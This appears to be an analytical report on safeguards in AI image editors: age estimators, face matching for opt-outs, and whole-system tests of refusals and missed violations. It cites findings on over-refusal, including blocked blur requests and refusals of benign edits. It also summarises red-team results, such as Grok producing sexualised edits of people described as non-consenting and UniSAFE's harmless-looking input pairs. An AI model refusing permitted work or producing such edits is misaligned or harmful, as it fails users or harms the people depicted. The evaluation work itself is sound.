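A vendor's low average error is weak evidence that its software will catch older teenagers. Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. But in the August 2025 tables, its newest algorithm passed 6.7% of 17-year-olds, while Idemia's passed 1.9%. The rankings also change with image resolution, demographics, the weight given to each age and the cut-off, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*.

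The newest results show further gains. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a cut-off of 25, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. That margin is wide enough that the leading algorithms may be equally good. In the same update, Entrust's algorithm put 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men below the cut-off although they were old enough. Those were the lowest and second-lowest rates NIST had recorded, but software with such rates would still turn away a noticeable number of adults.

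### Who gets the wrong age

Average results hide large differences between groups. NIST uses region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. Its East Africa group, for instance, covers Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania. The table covers five algorithms, some strong and some weak, from Hanaoka and colleagues' 2025 update. It shows how many 17-year-olds each one passed as adults at a cut-off of 25.

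| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, East Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, East Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 3% | 1.3% | 3% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Czech Technical University 001 | 46% | 12% | 4% | 17% | 5% | 3% |
| Dermalog 002 | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

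Innovatrics' algorithm had an average error of 2.3 years on the immigration portraits, the second lowest of all 33, yet it passed about one in six East African girls of 17, compared with only one in fifty boys from the same region. The margin of error for the girls is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. A company that chose this software for its low average error could protect East African girls much less well than anyone else in the table.

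Across all 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms passed a larger share of girls than of boys. Make-up may be part of the reason, but the evaluation didn't measure its effect. Results also varied by algorithm and region. Dermalog's older algorithm did worst on East European girls, and Neurotechnology's passed more East African boys than girls. Neurotechnology's pass rate for 17-year-old boys ranged from 6% for East Europe to 84% for West Africa.

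A small bias can produce gaps of this kind near a cut-off. In the worked example, 2% of 17-year-olds pass a cut-off of 25. If the software overestimates one group's age by two years on average, 7% of that group's 17-year-olds pass.

In the Sora card, OpenAI acknowledged research suggesting that age estimation models may systematically underestimate the ages of people from certain racial groups. An image editor with that fault would refuse more photos of adults from those groups. A single system could mistake too many girls from one region for women and too many women from another for girls. Unequal refusals can also have other causes, such as how a generator handles prompts about girls.

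OpenAI has published no demographic breakdown for either classifier. In the Sora card, it promised to learn more about possible biases over the following months. The GPT-4o card, published three months later, has several tables on the sex, race and skin tone of the people its generator draws, but none on how well the classifier judges the ages of people in uploaded photos. Both subjects matter, but only errors in judging age can remove a real child's protection.

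An age estimator with an overall recall of 97% can still fail badly for a minority. If recall were only 80% for a group making up one tenth of the children in a test, and about 99% for the other children, overall recall would still be 97%. NIST found differences of this size often enough among commercial estimators that OpenAI should check for them and publish the results.

There is some evidence that developers can reduce demographic gaps. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that ROC's February 2026 algorithm had the lowest average errors of any submission for people born in West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. By May, Biometric Update was reporting smaller gaps among the newest algorithms generally. These figures are averages, so developers should also measure how many older teenagers in each group pass,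 as Innovatrics' earlier results show.

### General-purpose models as judges of age

A service could instead ask a multimodal model, which processes both images and text, how old the person in a photo looks. This would be convenient because companies such as OpenAI already use these models to review a photo and its instruction together. *VLAgeBench* (2026) tests three such models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.2 Vision, on two public collections of faces covering a wide range of ages. The models had to estimate age in years without any training for the task.

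All three general models showed demographic bias, so a service that replaces a specialised estimator with a general model still needs to test each demographic group separately. The three were also sensitive to the wording of the prompt, unlike a specialised estimator, which takes only an image. Rewriting the instructions for a monitor that relies on a general model could therefore change which teenagers it treats as adults, and the service would have to repeat its age tests after every such edit.

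The three models date from 2024, and current ones may well estimate age better. They can also use the rest of the picture, an advantage that NIST's tests of cropped official portraits can't measure. A school uniform, a cake with sixteen candles or a caption about a year 10 trip may reveal more than the face does. OpenAI's under-18 classifier for Sora used a little of this context by checking any accompanying text for references to a minor. Context can also mislead, because adults may wear school uniforms to fancy-dress parties or be photographed with someone else's birthday cake. A fair test would need ordinary snapshots of people of known age, from about 15 to 22, with results for each sex and ethnic group.

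## Tests of recognising people and public figures

A generator can apply a rule about children without knowing which child is in the photo, but applying a rule about a particular person requires identifying them. If a senator has asked OpenAI not to depict her, her request has no effect on an uploaded photo unless some part of the system recognises her.

### Four ways to find out who someone is

The simplest evidence of who is in a photo is the user's text, which may include a name. The photo may also contain clues, such as a caption, a name badge or the name on a football shirt. Both kinds of evidence can mislead. For example, the name on a football shirt is often that of a famous player, not the person wearing it.

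A multimodal model may also recognise the face itself, because its training data included many captioned pictures of that person. This takes no extra work from the developer, but the developer doesn't choose whose faces the model learns. The remaining option is for the developer to store the faces of particular people in a face-matching gallery and compare every upload with them. Only a gallery could reliably recognise a private person whom nobody has named.

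The methods OpenAI has documented mostly check text. Besides removing names from prompts, Sora had text blocklists and a filter for attempts to depict people in harmful or misleading ways. OpenAI also mentioned a monitor meant to ensure close review of videos with "recognizable individuals", but it didn't explain how the monitor would detect that someone was recognisable or describe a gallery of faces. When OpenAI offered public figures an opt-out from ChatGPT's images in 2025, it didn't explain how the system would recognise them in uploaded photos. The age classifier it ran on those uploads did not identify people. OpenAI may have tools it hasn't described, but outsiders can't assume that an opt-out covers uploaded photos.

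### From a face to a match

In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother of NIST describes how a gallery search works. After aligning the face and computing its embedding, the software gives each person in the gallery a similarity score and sorts the scores. If the highest score reaches the threshold, the software reports a match. A gallery entry could hold just an embedding and a note that the person objects to edits, without a name.

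Face recognition algorithms do not score similarity on a common scale. Grother compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair at 6,803.72 and another at 0.4118, and both scores indicated a strong match. An algorithm from 2014 scored it at 0.562, which was too low to count as a match. A developer who switches to new software therefore has to choose a new match threshold.

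Police often search without a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, and an investigator reviews them. If the person isn't in the gallery, every face on that list is wrong, so the method makes sense only with human review. A generator that answers in seconds needs a threshold, and it can then miss a listed person or wrongly match an unlisted person to someone on the list.

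### Why a long list catches the wrong people

The false match rate is the chance that photos of two different people score above the threshold. Grother notes that Apple claims a rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which compares a face with a single stored one. For a gallery search, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the chance that an unlisted person matches at least one of N listed people as

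P(any false match) = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ,

where FMR is the false match rate. With a rate of one in a million and 10,000 listed people, the result is about 1%.

| People in the gallery | FMR of 1 in 1 million | FMR of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

A search that wrongly flags 1% of unlisted people can still be wrong most of the time, because most uploads show people who aren't on the list. Suppose users upload a million photos of one person each, and 1,000 of them show somebody listed. The search would wrongly flag about 10,000 of the others, so even if it found every listed person, only about 9% of its flags would be right. Precision would be much higher for a list of celebrities, because users upload their pictures more often. If one photo in twenty showed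 a listed person, about 84% of the flags would be right. False matches are more likely in group photos. With 20 unlisted wedding guests in one picture, the chance of at least one false match is about 18%.

An operator can deal with false matches by setting a stricter threshold, which misses more of the listed people, or by investigating each match. NIST gives the example of a casino that has a list of 500 known cheats and 10,000 visitors a day. At a false match rate of one in a million, staff can expect five false alarms a day, and they can check each one by taking more photos or looking at the visitor's car and companions. An image service doesn't have that information about a woman in someone else's photo.

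The formula assumes that the software makes each comparison separately. NIST says most search algorithms do, but a significant minority don't. Some organise the whole gallery into an index, and their false positives can stay roughly constant as the gallery grows. This would help a service with a long opt-out list. But NIST warns that deleting someone from such an index may not be simple, which matters if people can later leave the list.

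### How accurate the best software is

Face recognition has improved enormously. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using later and more difficult photos. His portrait ranked first with a high score even when the search used a 2014 photo taken in full profile. He concludes that a search with a leading recent algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the gallery, the stored photo isn't too old, and the new image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. These conditions are substantial, but a decade ago the conclusion would have been false even if they were met.

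Larger tests support the same conclusion. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in 2023 that Idemia's algorithm was correct 99.88% of the time in NIST's mugshot test with 12 million faces. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of people in the database at a threshold where one in a thousand searches for people not in it produced a false match. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had ranked first in the 12-million mugshot search and had cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates, so it is evidence of continued progress but doesn't show how many errors remain.

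Faces are easier to recognise in photos taken for official purposes than in family snapshots. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that accuracy is much lower and harder to measure in uncontrolled settings. Very small faces can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows a face image of 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against a different person. The face of a guest at the back of a wedding photo may be about that size, so a service would do better to skip such faces than to try to match them.

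Age also affects recognition. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who were enrolled in their early teens and photographed again ten years later, though some other algorithms did much better. A girl who opted out at 14 might therefore need to send a new picture every few years to stay protected.

Grother's condition about manipulation is a problem for image editors because all their outputs are manipulated. A service that tries to recognise people should search with the uploaded photo before the generator changes it, although the user may have already edited that photo.

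### Whose faces the software confuses

Public concern about demographic errors grew after *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified faces as male or female. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. That study didn't test recognition, but NIST did in 2019 and found that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups.

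Since then, errors have fallen overall and some developers have reduced the differences between groups. But leading algorithms still generally make more errors with some groups than with others, according to NIST, and the gaps are much larger for false matches than for misses. False matches are more common among women, people with Asian or African faces, the old and the very young, with exceptions for some algorithms.

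NIST tested how often face recognition algorithms return false matches, using a gallery of about 350,000 adults photographed at border crossings. For one algorithm, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery returned a false match, compared with 1 in 1,300 for East European men. Part of this roughly 80-fold difference arises because the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and only 17,188 East European men. False matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and region, so searches for the women had more chances of producing one. Dividing each group's rate by the number of people from that group in the gallery leaves a difference of roughly 15 times.

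Differences in false positive rates between demographic groups depend heavily on the software. NIST cites one algorithm whose rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and another for which no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. Age adds to the effect of sex and region. In one-to-one comparisons with an algorithm from Innovatrics, the false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. NIST set a much looser threshold for these comparisons than a large gallery would need, so the differences between groups matter more than the rates themselves.

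Better photos wouldn't remove these gaps. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches happen even with pristine images, because an algorithm can give consistently higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group. This can happen when the algorithm was trained on too few photos of that group.

NIST gives an invented example of a gallery that lists 20,000 women, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 men, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. An unlisted woman has an 18% chance of a false match, and an unlisted man less than 1%. If this were an image editor's opt-out list, women who had never opted out would often be unable to edit their own portraits. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives. Developers should follow that advice, although the system would then miss more people in the other groups who had opted out.

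### Which celebrities models recognise

A developer could ask a multimodal model whether a photo shows somebody famous, instead of matching the photo against a gallery of known faces. The tests of this are small and mostly cover open models, but in all of them the models were much better at recognising people who are internationally famous.

*Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data* (2025) compares how well several models recognise German and international celebrities. The best result for international celebrities was 93%, but no model recognised more than 18% of the German ones. The gap was only 5 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen and MiniCPM models, which means they recognised at most 28% of the international celebrities. Their small gap therefore reflects poor recognition of both groups, not fairness.

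In *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025), the model LLaVA-NeXT named five of nine Western celebrities but failed on the Asian ones. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports results for InternVL3.5-14B on four photos each of several very famous people. The model correctly named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time and Cristiano Ronaldo once, but it never correctly named Lionel Messi or the BTS singer J-Hope. It mistook Messi for Ronaldo twice and gave a different wrong name for each picture of J-Hope. A confident wrong name is worse for a safeguard than "I don't know", because the safeguard could then apply one person's opt-out to somebody else.

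Newer and larger models may recognise many more people, but they can only learn faces that appear with names in their training data, and German television presenters will probably always appear there less often than American presidents. A generator that can draw Messi from his name has learned a link from the name to the face, but it may still fail to name him from a photo, so the ability to draw someone isn't safe evidence of the ability to recognise them.

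Some models decline to name anyone. Phi-3-Vision gave little useful information about most of the celebrities in *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs*, which attributes this to a policy of blocking human faces. Such a refusal protects strangers from users who want to identify them, but it doesn't show whether the model could have recognised the face. A service might still use a model's recognition internally to apply a rule without telling the user a name. Anyone testing a safeguard should therefore measure whether a model recognises a person separately from whether it names them.

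### The dilemma and three replies

To honour one person's objection, a company has to scan the faces of people who never objected. It can avoid building a gallery of faces by relying on the model's ability to recognise celebrities, but then it can't offer private people the same protection. A senator's opt-out might work, but a colleague who objects to being edited into a beach scene would not be protected.

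One reply is to write rules that apply to every real face, such as a ban on edits that undress people. This is clearly the best approach for the worst edits, but it works less well for edits that some people would welcome and others would hate. Allowing the beach picture for everyone would ignore the colleague's objection, while banning it for everyone would deny her friends a harmless joke.

Another option is to list only volunteers. The list may then stay short enough to keep false matches rare, though biometric law still makes it risky to scan strangers in other people's uploads. The company would also have to check that volunteers enrol their own faces, or a politician's aide could enrol a rival's critics to block satire of them. A sensible compromise would be to search only when a request puts someone into a new realistic scene, and not for edits such as brightening the sky. If one upload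 in twenty needed a search, the service would scan about 95% fewer photos and make correspondingly fewer false matches.

The least intrusive form of matching, suggested by Sora's "characters" feature, compares an upload only with the user's own enrolled face. This is one-to-one verification, so the chance of a false match doesn't grow with the size of a list. At a false match rate of one in a million, a man would be very unlikely to pass off a photo of his ex-partner as a photo of himself. Identical twins are an exception, and by Grother's figures about 0.7% of Americans have one. The method suits risky edits that a service wants to allow only for selfies. But it can't establish whether a friend agreed to have a party hat added to their photo or whether a family wants its grandmother's portrait restored, and the software still has to analyse the friend's face to rule out a match with the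 user.

### Fame depends on where you ask

A public-figure rule is also difficult to apply because someone has to decide who belongs in the gallery. J-Hope has fans all over the world, yet InternVL3.5 never recognised him. A newsreader may be well known in Germany but unknown in the United States, and the mayor of a small town is a public figure to its residents but to almost nobody else.

Adding less famous public figures to the list makes it fairer but increases the number of false matches. The Federation of American Scientists mentions MS-Celeb-1M, a training dataset with pictures of about 100,000 public figures. With a list that long and a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, nearly one in ten ordinary people would be wrongly matched to a public figure. A list of 500 world leaders and film stars would cause hardly any false matches but would leave out mayors and newsreaders.

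Even a perfect match would only identify the woman in the photo as the mayor. The service can judge whether a picture of her concerns her public role from what the user asks to show her doing, and it doesn't need a gallery of known faces for that.

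## Tests of refusals and missed violations in whole systems

A face matcher or an age classifier is only one part of an image service, and another part may catch what it misses. Developers therefore also test the complete system by sending it requests and recording what a user would see. They count missed violations, where a forbidden image reaches the user, and over-refusals, where the system refuses an acceptable request. They need both counts to judge a system, because one that refused everything would never miss a violation.

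### The price of extra refusals

OpenAI published counts of both refusals and missed violations for the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025. Outside testers had tried to get forbidden images out of it, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into a test it could rerun automatically. It ran the test once with only the checks on prompts and finished images, and again with the chat model also able to decline a request before calling the image tool. OpenAI did the same with thousands of synthetic conversations, some with uploaded images, and with text prompts meant to resemble real use.

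| Test | Safe, without chat refusals | Not over-refusing, without | Safe, with chat refusals | Not over-refusing, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' conversations | 0.955 | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.969 | 0.899 | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Prompts resembling real use | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the testers' conversations, chat refusals cut missed violations from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. OpenAI doesn't give the denominators. If they are equal, the system wrongly refused about five more requests for each violation it prevented. That number would be lower if the testers sent far more forbidden requests than permitted ones.

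The chat model may have been good at telling forbidden requests from permitted ones, or it may simply have refused more of everything. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates these two possibilities with a standard model from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a system refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Then

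d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F)).

A higher d′ means that the system's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower c means that it refuses more overall. With OpenAI's safe score used as H, adding chat refusals lowers d′ from 3.26 to 2.96 and c from −0.07 to −0.42. By this measure, the chat model made the system more cautious and, if anything, slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The calculation is rough because the safe score can also count harmless pictures that the generator drew in response to harmful requests.

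Most of the increase in over-refusals came from requests about violence, abuse and hate. On 1,266 of the testers' examples in this category, over-refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%, compared with a rise from 8.8% to 11.6% on 364 examples about erotic content. OpenAI had said it wanted to be more permissive in borderline cases of violence and bullying, where it is hard to distinguish mockery of someone else from a joke about oneself. The chat model's caution could block users such as the professor who wants a cruel caricature of his own bald head.

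Chat refusals made almost no difference on the prompts resembling real use, presumably because few of those prompts were borderline. The share of missed violations on them was about 7%, higher than when people were trying to break the rules. OpenAI calls the set representative of real use, but it took the examples from across its safety categories, and a 7% violation rate seems implausibly high for everyday pictures. The prompts were all text, so the result doesn't cover edits to uploaded photos.

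### Sexual content with and without a real likeness

The Sora 2 results, from September 2025, are more directly about real people, because OpenAI tested sexual videos that used someone's likeness separately from those that didn't. Its cards for GPT-4o, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't separate the two.

OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which is meant to comply with any request. It then tested whether the filters on video frames, captions and audio transcripts blocked the forbidden results and allowed the rest.

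| Content | Unsafe videos missed | Permitted videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, with a likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Sexual, without a likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |

On sexual content, the filters missed fewer violations and wrongly blocked fewer acceptable videos when a video used someone's likeness. A lower threshold would have reduced missed violations but increased wrongful blocks, so something else must explain the improvement. OpenAI applied additional classifiers to videos of real people, and these may work well. The task may also be easier, since a filter can block a video of a real person undressed without assessing its artistic merit.

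The difference in missed violations could also be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts each category had. With 250 unsafe videos in each group, chance could fairly easily produce the difference, but with 1,000 in each it almost certainly couldn't.

The test covered only the filters on finished videos. At launch, Sora was also supposed to block every real person except users who had agreed to appear through its likeness feature. That block was the main protection for a woman whose former partner had her photo, and the table doesn't show how often it worked.

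### Two checks on the same images

OpenAI published enough detail about ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, to show how the system's checks work together. OpenAI generated 3,112 images in the ordinary "instant" mode from prompts designed to produce violations of any kind, so only some can have involved real people. A grading model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then worked out which of the violating images each check would have caught. For the slower "thinking" mode, it ran the same prompts more than once because the first run produced too few violating images to measure recall well.

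| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the prompt check alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by either | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
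| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The percentages from "caught by the image check" to "missed by both" are shares of the violating images. In instant mode, both checks caught the same 469 images, the image check alone caught 129 and the prompt check alone caught 60. The image check has higher recall and can see the actual picture, but without the prompt check, 87 violating images would have got through instead of 27.

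Two checks help most when they fail on different images. If the failures in instant mode had been unrelated, about 20 images would have gotten past both checks. In fact 27 did, so the checks share some weaknesses, but not many.

Thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture. However, the checks caught a smaller share of the violating images that remained, and the final rates were almost the same. The share probably fell because the model had already handled the blatant requests, leaving images that are hard for any filter to judge, rather than because the checks had become worse. On these prompts, the training mostly prevented images that the filters would have stopped anyway. It would make a larger difference in a service with weak filters or none.

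OpenAI reports that 99.1% of attempts in instant mode ended safely. That figure would be the same if the checks had also blocked many harmless pictures. The grader found nothing wrong with 2,427 of the images, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of those the checks would have stopped. A false positive rate of 5% would mean about 120 of them, and a rate of 20% nearly 500. OpenAI had published over-refusal scores for both GPT-4o and Sora 2, so omitting such scores here was a step backwards.

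### Images 2.5 and the rate nobody can calculate

The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 also has no over-refusal score, but it breaks the results down by subject. OpenAI ran the same adversarial prompts on two models, Sunburst and Flare, and on Images 2.0 for comparison. An unsafe image reached the user's screen in 1.09% of requests to Sunburst and 1.41% of requests to Flare.

| Subject of the prompts | Sunburst: safe image | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe image shown | Images 2.0: unsafe image shown |
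|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

The service relied almost entirely on blocking to handle sexual prompts, while most political prompts produced an acceptable picture. If the blocks failed, sexual images would be the main problem.

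None of the differences in how often the systems showed unsafe images is statistically significant, including the apparent fourfold improvement on sexual content. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts, but all the percentages in the sexual row are consistent with 193 prompts. If that is the number, Sunburst showed one unsafe image and Images 2.0 showed four. With one failure in 193 attempts, the true rate for such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3%.

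OpenAI's "other" category includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, such as the picture of an ex-partner drunk on a park bench, along with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to talk the model out of its rules and image-based requests. The 1.64% is therefore an average over very different kinds of request. The percentages fit a set of about 914 prompts, which would mean 15 unsafe images. If a fifth of those prompts concerned real people, the rate for real people could be anywhere from zero, if none of the failures involved them, to about 8%, if all the failures did. OpenAI must have the labels needed to separate these cases and could easily publish the rate for real people.

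Images 2.0 had an unsafe rate of 0.87% in its own card and 1.64% in the later one. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may have used harder prompts or a stricter grader, or changed the filters, so the higher rate doesn't show that Images 2.0 became twice as dangerous over the summer.

### Figures from other companies and outside testers

Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. Google publishes detailed scores for picture quality. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), for example, gives the model 1,026 points for editing characters, with a margin of 6, on a scale calculated from people's preferences between pairs of images. The same card describes safety tests by automated systems, specialist teams and evaluators outside the development team, but gives no rate of violations or refusals. Three other Google DeepMind cards also omit these rates: *Gemini 3.1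 Flash Image* (2026), *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and, for its video model, *Gemini Omni Flash* (May 2026).

Google does report some safety numbers for text output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* lists a change of −10.4% in unjustified refusals compared with an earlier model, but without the starting level, readers can't tell whether such refusals are common or rare. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one user complains that the filter flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle as unsuitable, and another that it makes swimwear advertising impossible. These cases may well be typical of that kind of work, but complaints can't show how often refusals happen, because people whose edits succeed have little reason to post.

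Microsoft's testers used methods ranging from simple prompts to advanced attacks over several rounds, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2 Model Card*, and the company concentrated on the safeguards in its products. For xAI, the most useful counts come from journalists. In January 2026, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photos of themselves to Grok and asked for sexualised edits, adding that the person shown had not consented or was especially vulnerable. Grok produced 45 sexualised images from 55 prompts in the first round and 29 from 43 in the second, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI Produces Sexualized Images in Recent Tests Despite New Restrictions*. The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance, but both rates are very high for requests that state that the person has not consented.

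Reuters reported that Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven responses. In other cases, it didn't answer, gave a generic error or generated an image of a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. All of these outcomes protect the person in the photo, but a developer needs to know which one occurred because an error may disappear when the servers are less busy.

Academic tests produce much higher failure rates than OpenAI's own. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote editing tasks in which the photo and the instruction each look harmless but together call for a harmful picture. Three AI models judged the results, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings. By this measure, 29.0% of GPT-5's edits and 51.6% of Gemini 2.5's were harmful. Both models also produced harmful output more often when making images than when writing text, and GPT-5's rate for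 text requests was 6.2%.

The gap between 29.0% and the 1.09% for Images 2.5 doesn't show that OpenAI is hiding something, because the academic researchers tested an older system, chose tasks that are hard for filters and used their own definition of harm. Lee and colleagues also warn that a low score may reflect poor instruction-following instead of good safeguards. That could well explain why the open model OmniGen2 scored 17.4%, against 31.3% for GPT-5, when a harmful picture took several editing steps.

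### Harmful instructions and harmful photos

A clearer way to find out what a system reacts to is to vary the photo and the instruction separately. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, did this with a test called EditSafetyBench. They took 660 images from an existing collection, half of them safe and half unsafe, spread evenly over 11 subjects such as violence, sexual content and politics. They paired every image with the same nine instructions, which made 5,940 pairs:

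- three neutral instructions, such as adjusting the brightness
- three that reduce risk, such as blurring sensitive or identifying details
- three harmful ones, such as adding unsafe elements

They sent all the pairs to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor, one hosted by Alibaba and one they ran themselves. The self-hosted Qwen model carried out every request. The table shows how often each of the other three blocked a request, counting persistent errors as blocks. Each cell covers 990 requests.

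| Photo and instruction | Gemini | GPT | Hosted Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Safe, risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Safe, harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe, neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe, risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Unsafe, harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

Across safe and unsafe photos, Gemini blocked 87.1% of harmful instructions and GPT blocked 81.6%. Whether the photo was safe made almost no difference to these rates. When the instruction was neutral, both systems allowed more than three quarters of edits to unsafe photos. Yang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards respond mainly to text. They suspect that particular words trigger some of the blocks, because GPT blocked one harmful instruction every time but allowed another, which a moderation tool had scored as equally risky, a third of the time.

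"Vision-blind" overstates the result. When a system blocks most harmful instructions because of their wording, the photo can affect few of the outcomes. With neutral instructions, unsafe photos raised the share of blocked requests by about 14 percentage points for Gemini and 16 for GPT. The effect was much stronger for sexual images. Averaged over all nine instructions, GPT carried out 60.4% of requests on the safe images in that category but only 14.8% on the unsafe ones. There was little or no difference for subjects such as hate, perhaps because nudity is easier to recognise than the meaning of a symbol.

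It is also debatable whether a system should block neutral edits to unsafe photos. Yang and colleagues count such blocks as a success but admit that others may disagree. Brightening a news photo of a bombing harms nobody, but sharpening a stolen nude could make it more harmful to the woman in it. A system might score high on this measure by refusing both edits.

Refusals of requests that would reduce risk are harder to defend. Gemini and GPT each refused about 200 of the 990 requests to make an unsafe photo safer or obscure part of it. Someone who wants to blur an injured person's face before sharing a photo is trying to protect that person. A refusal leaves the user with only the original photo, which is worse for the injured person.

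When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 200 everyday photos, both systems refused far fewer harmless edits. Gemini's over-refusal rate fell to 3.6% and GPT's to 0.7%. But GPT also blocked fewer harmful instructions, 68.5% instead of 81.6%, apparently because the photos looked innocent. This is worrying for portraits, since most photos that people misuse look innocent too.

The study has several limits. The models were already old when the study was published, and newer ones such as Images 2.5 come with a check that considers the photo and instruction together. The researchers used the companies' programming interfaces, so the results leave out the chat model that can decline a request in ChatGPT. They also recorded only whether a system returned a picture, so a model that returned a harmless image in response to a harmful instruction would count as having allowed it.

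EditSafetyBench's most serious gap for this topic is that it doesn't test photos of real people separately. Its political images may include politicians, and GPT allowed 70.4% of requests on the unsafe ones while Gemini allowed 34.8%, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a recognisable face. Other researchers deliberately avoid real faces. *VETO* (2026) describes a set of harmful editing tasks whose source photos all came from an image generator, partly to protect people's privacy. Such photos work for testing whether a system will undress a person or invent a scandal. They can't test rules that depend on who somebody is, such as rules about senators or people who have opted out, because the faces don't belong to real people.

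### From a test score to ordinary use

OpenAI warns in both of its 2026 cards that its adversarial prompts don't represent normal traffic. Suppose a service makes N images, a share a of them comes from requests like those in the test, and the rest are ordinary. If the unsafe rates for the two groups are u and v, then

unsafe images shown = N · (a·u + (1 − a)·v).

OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 estimates only u, the unsafe rate for requests like those in the test, at 1.09%. If one in a thousand of the 4 billion weekly images came from such requests, and ordinary requests never went wrong, users would see about 44,000 unsafe images a week. If it were one in 100,000, they would see about 440. An unsafe rate of one in a million among ordinary requests would add about 4,000, more than the total in the second case. These inputs are invented, but the range of results shows that u alone is a poor guide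 to total harm.

The formula also treats requests as unrelated. A man who wants a humiliating picture of a particular woman may try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of producing an unsafe image, he would have about a 42% chance of getting at least one in fifty attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the company may notice the pattern and suspend him, but a test of single prompts doesn't measure either effect.

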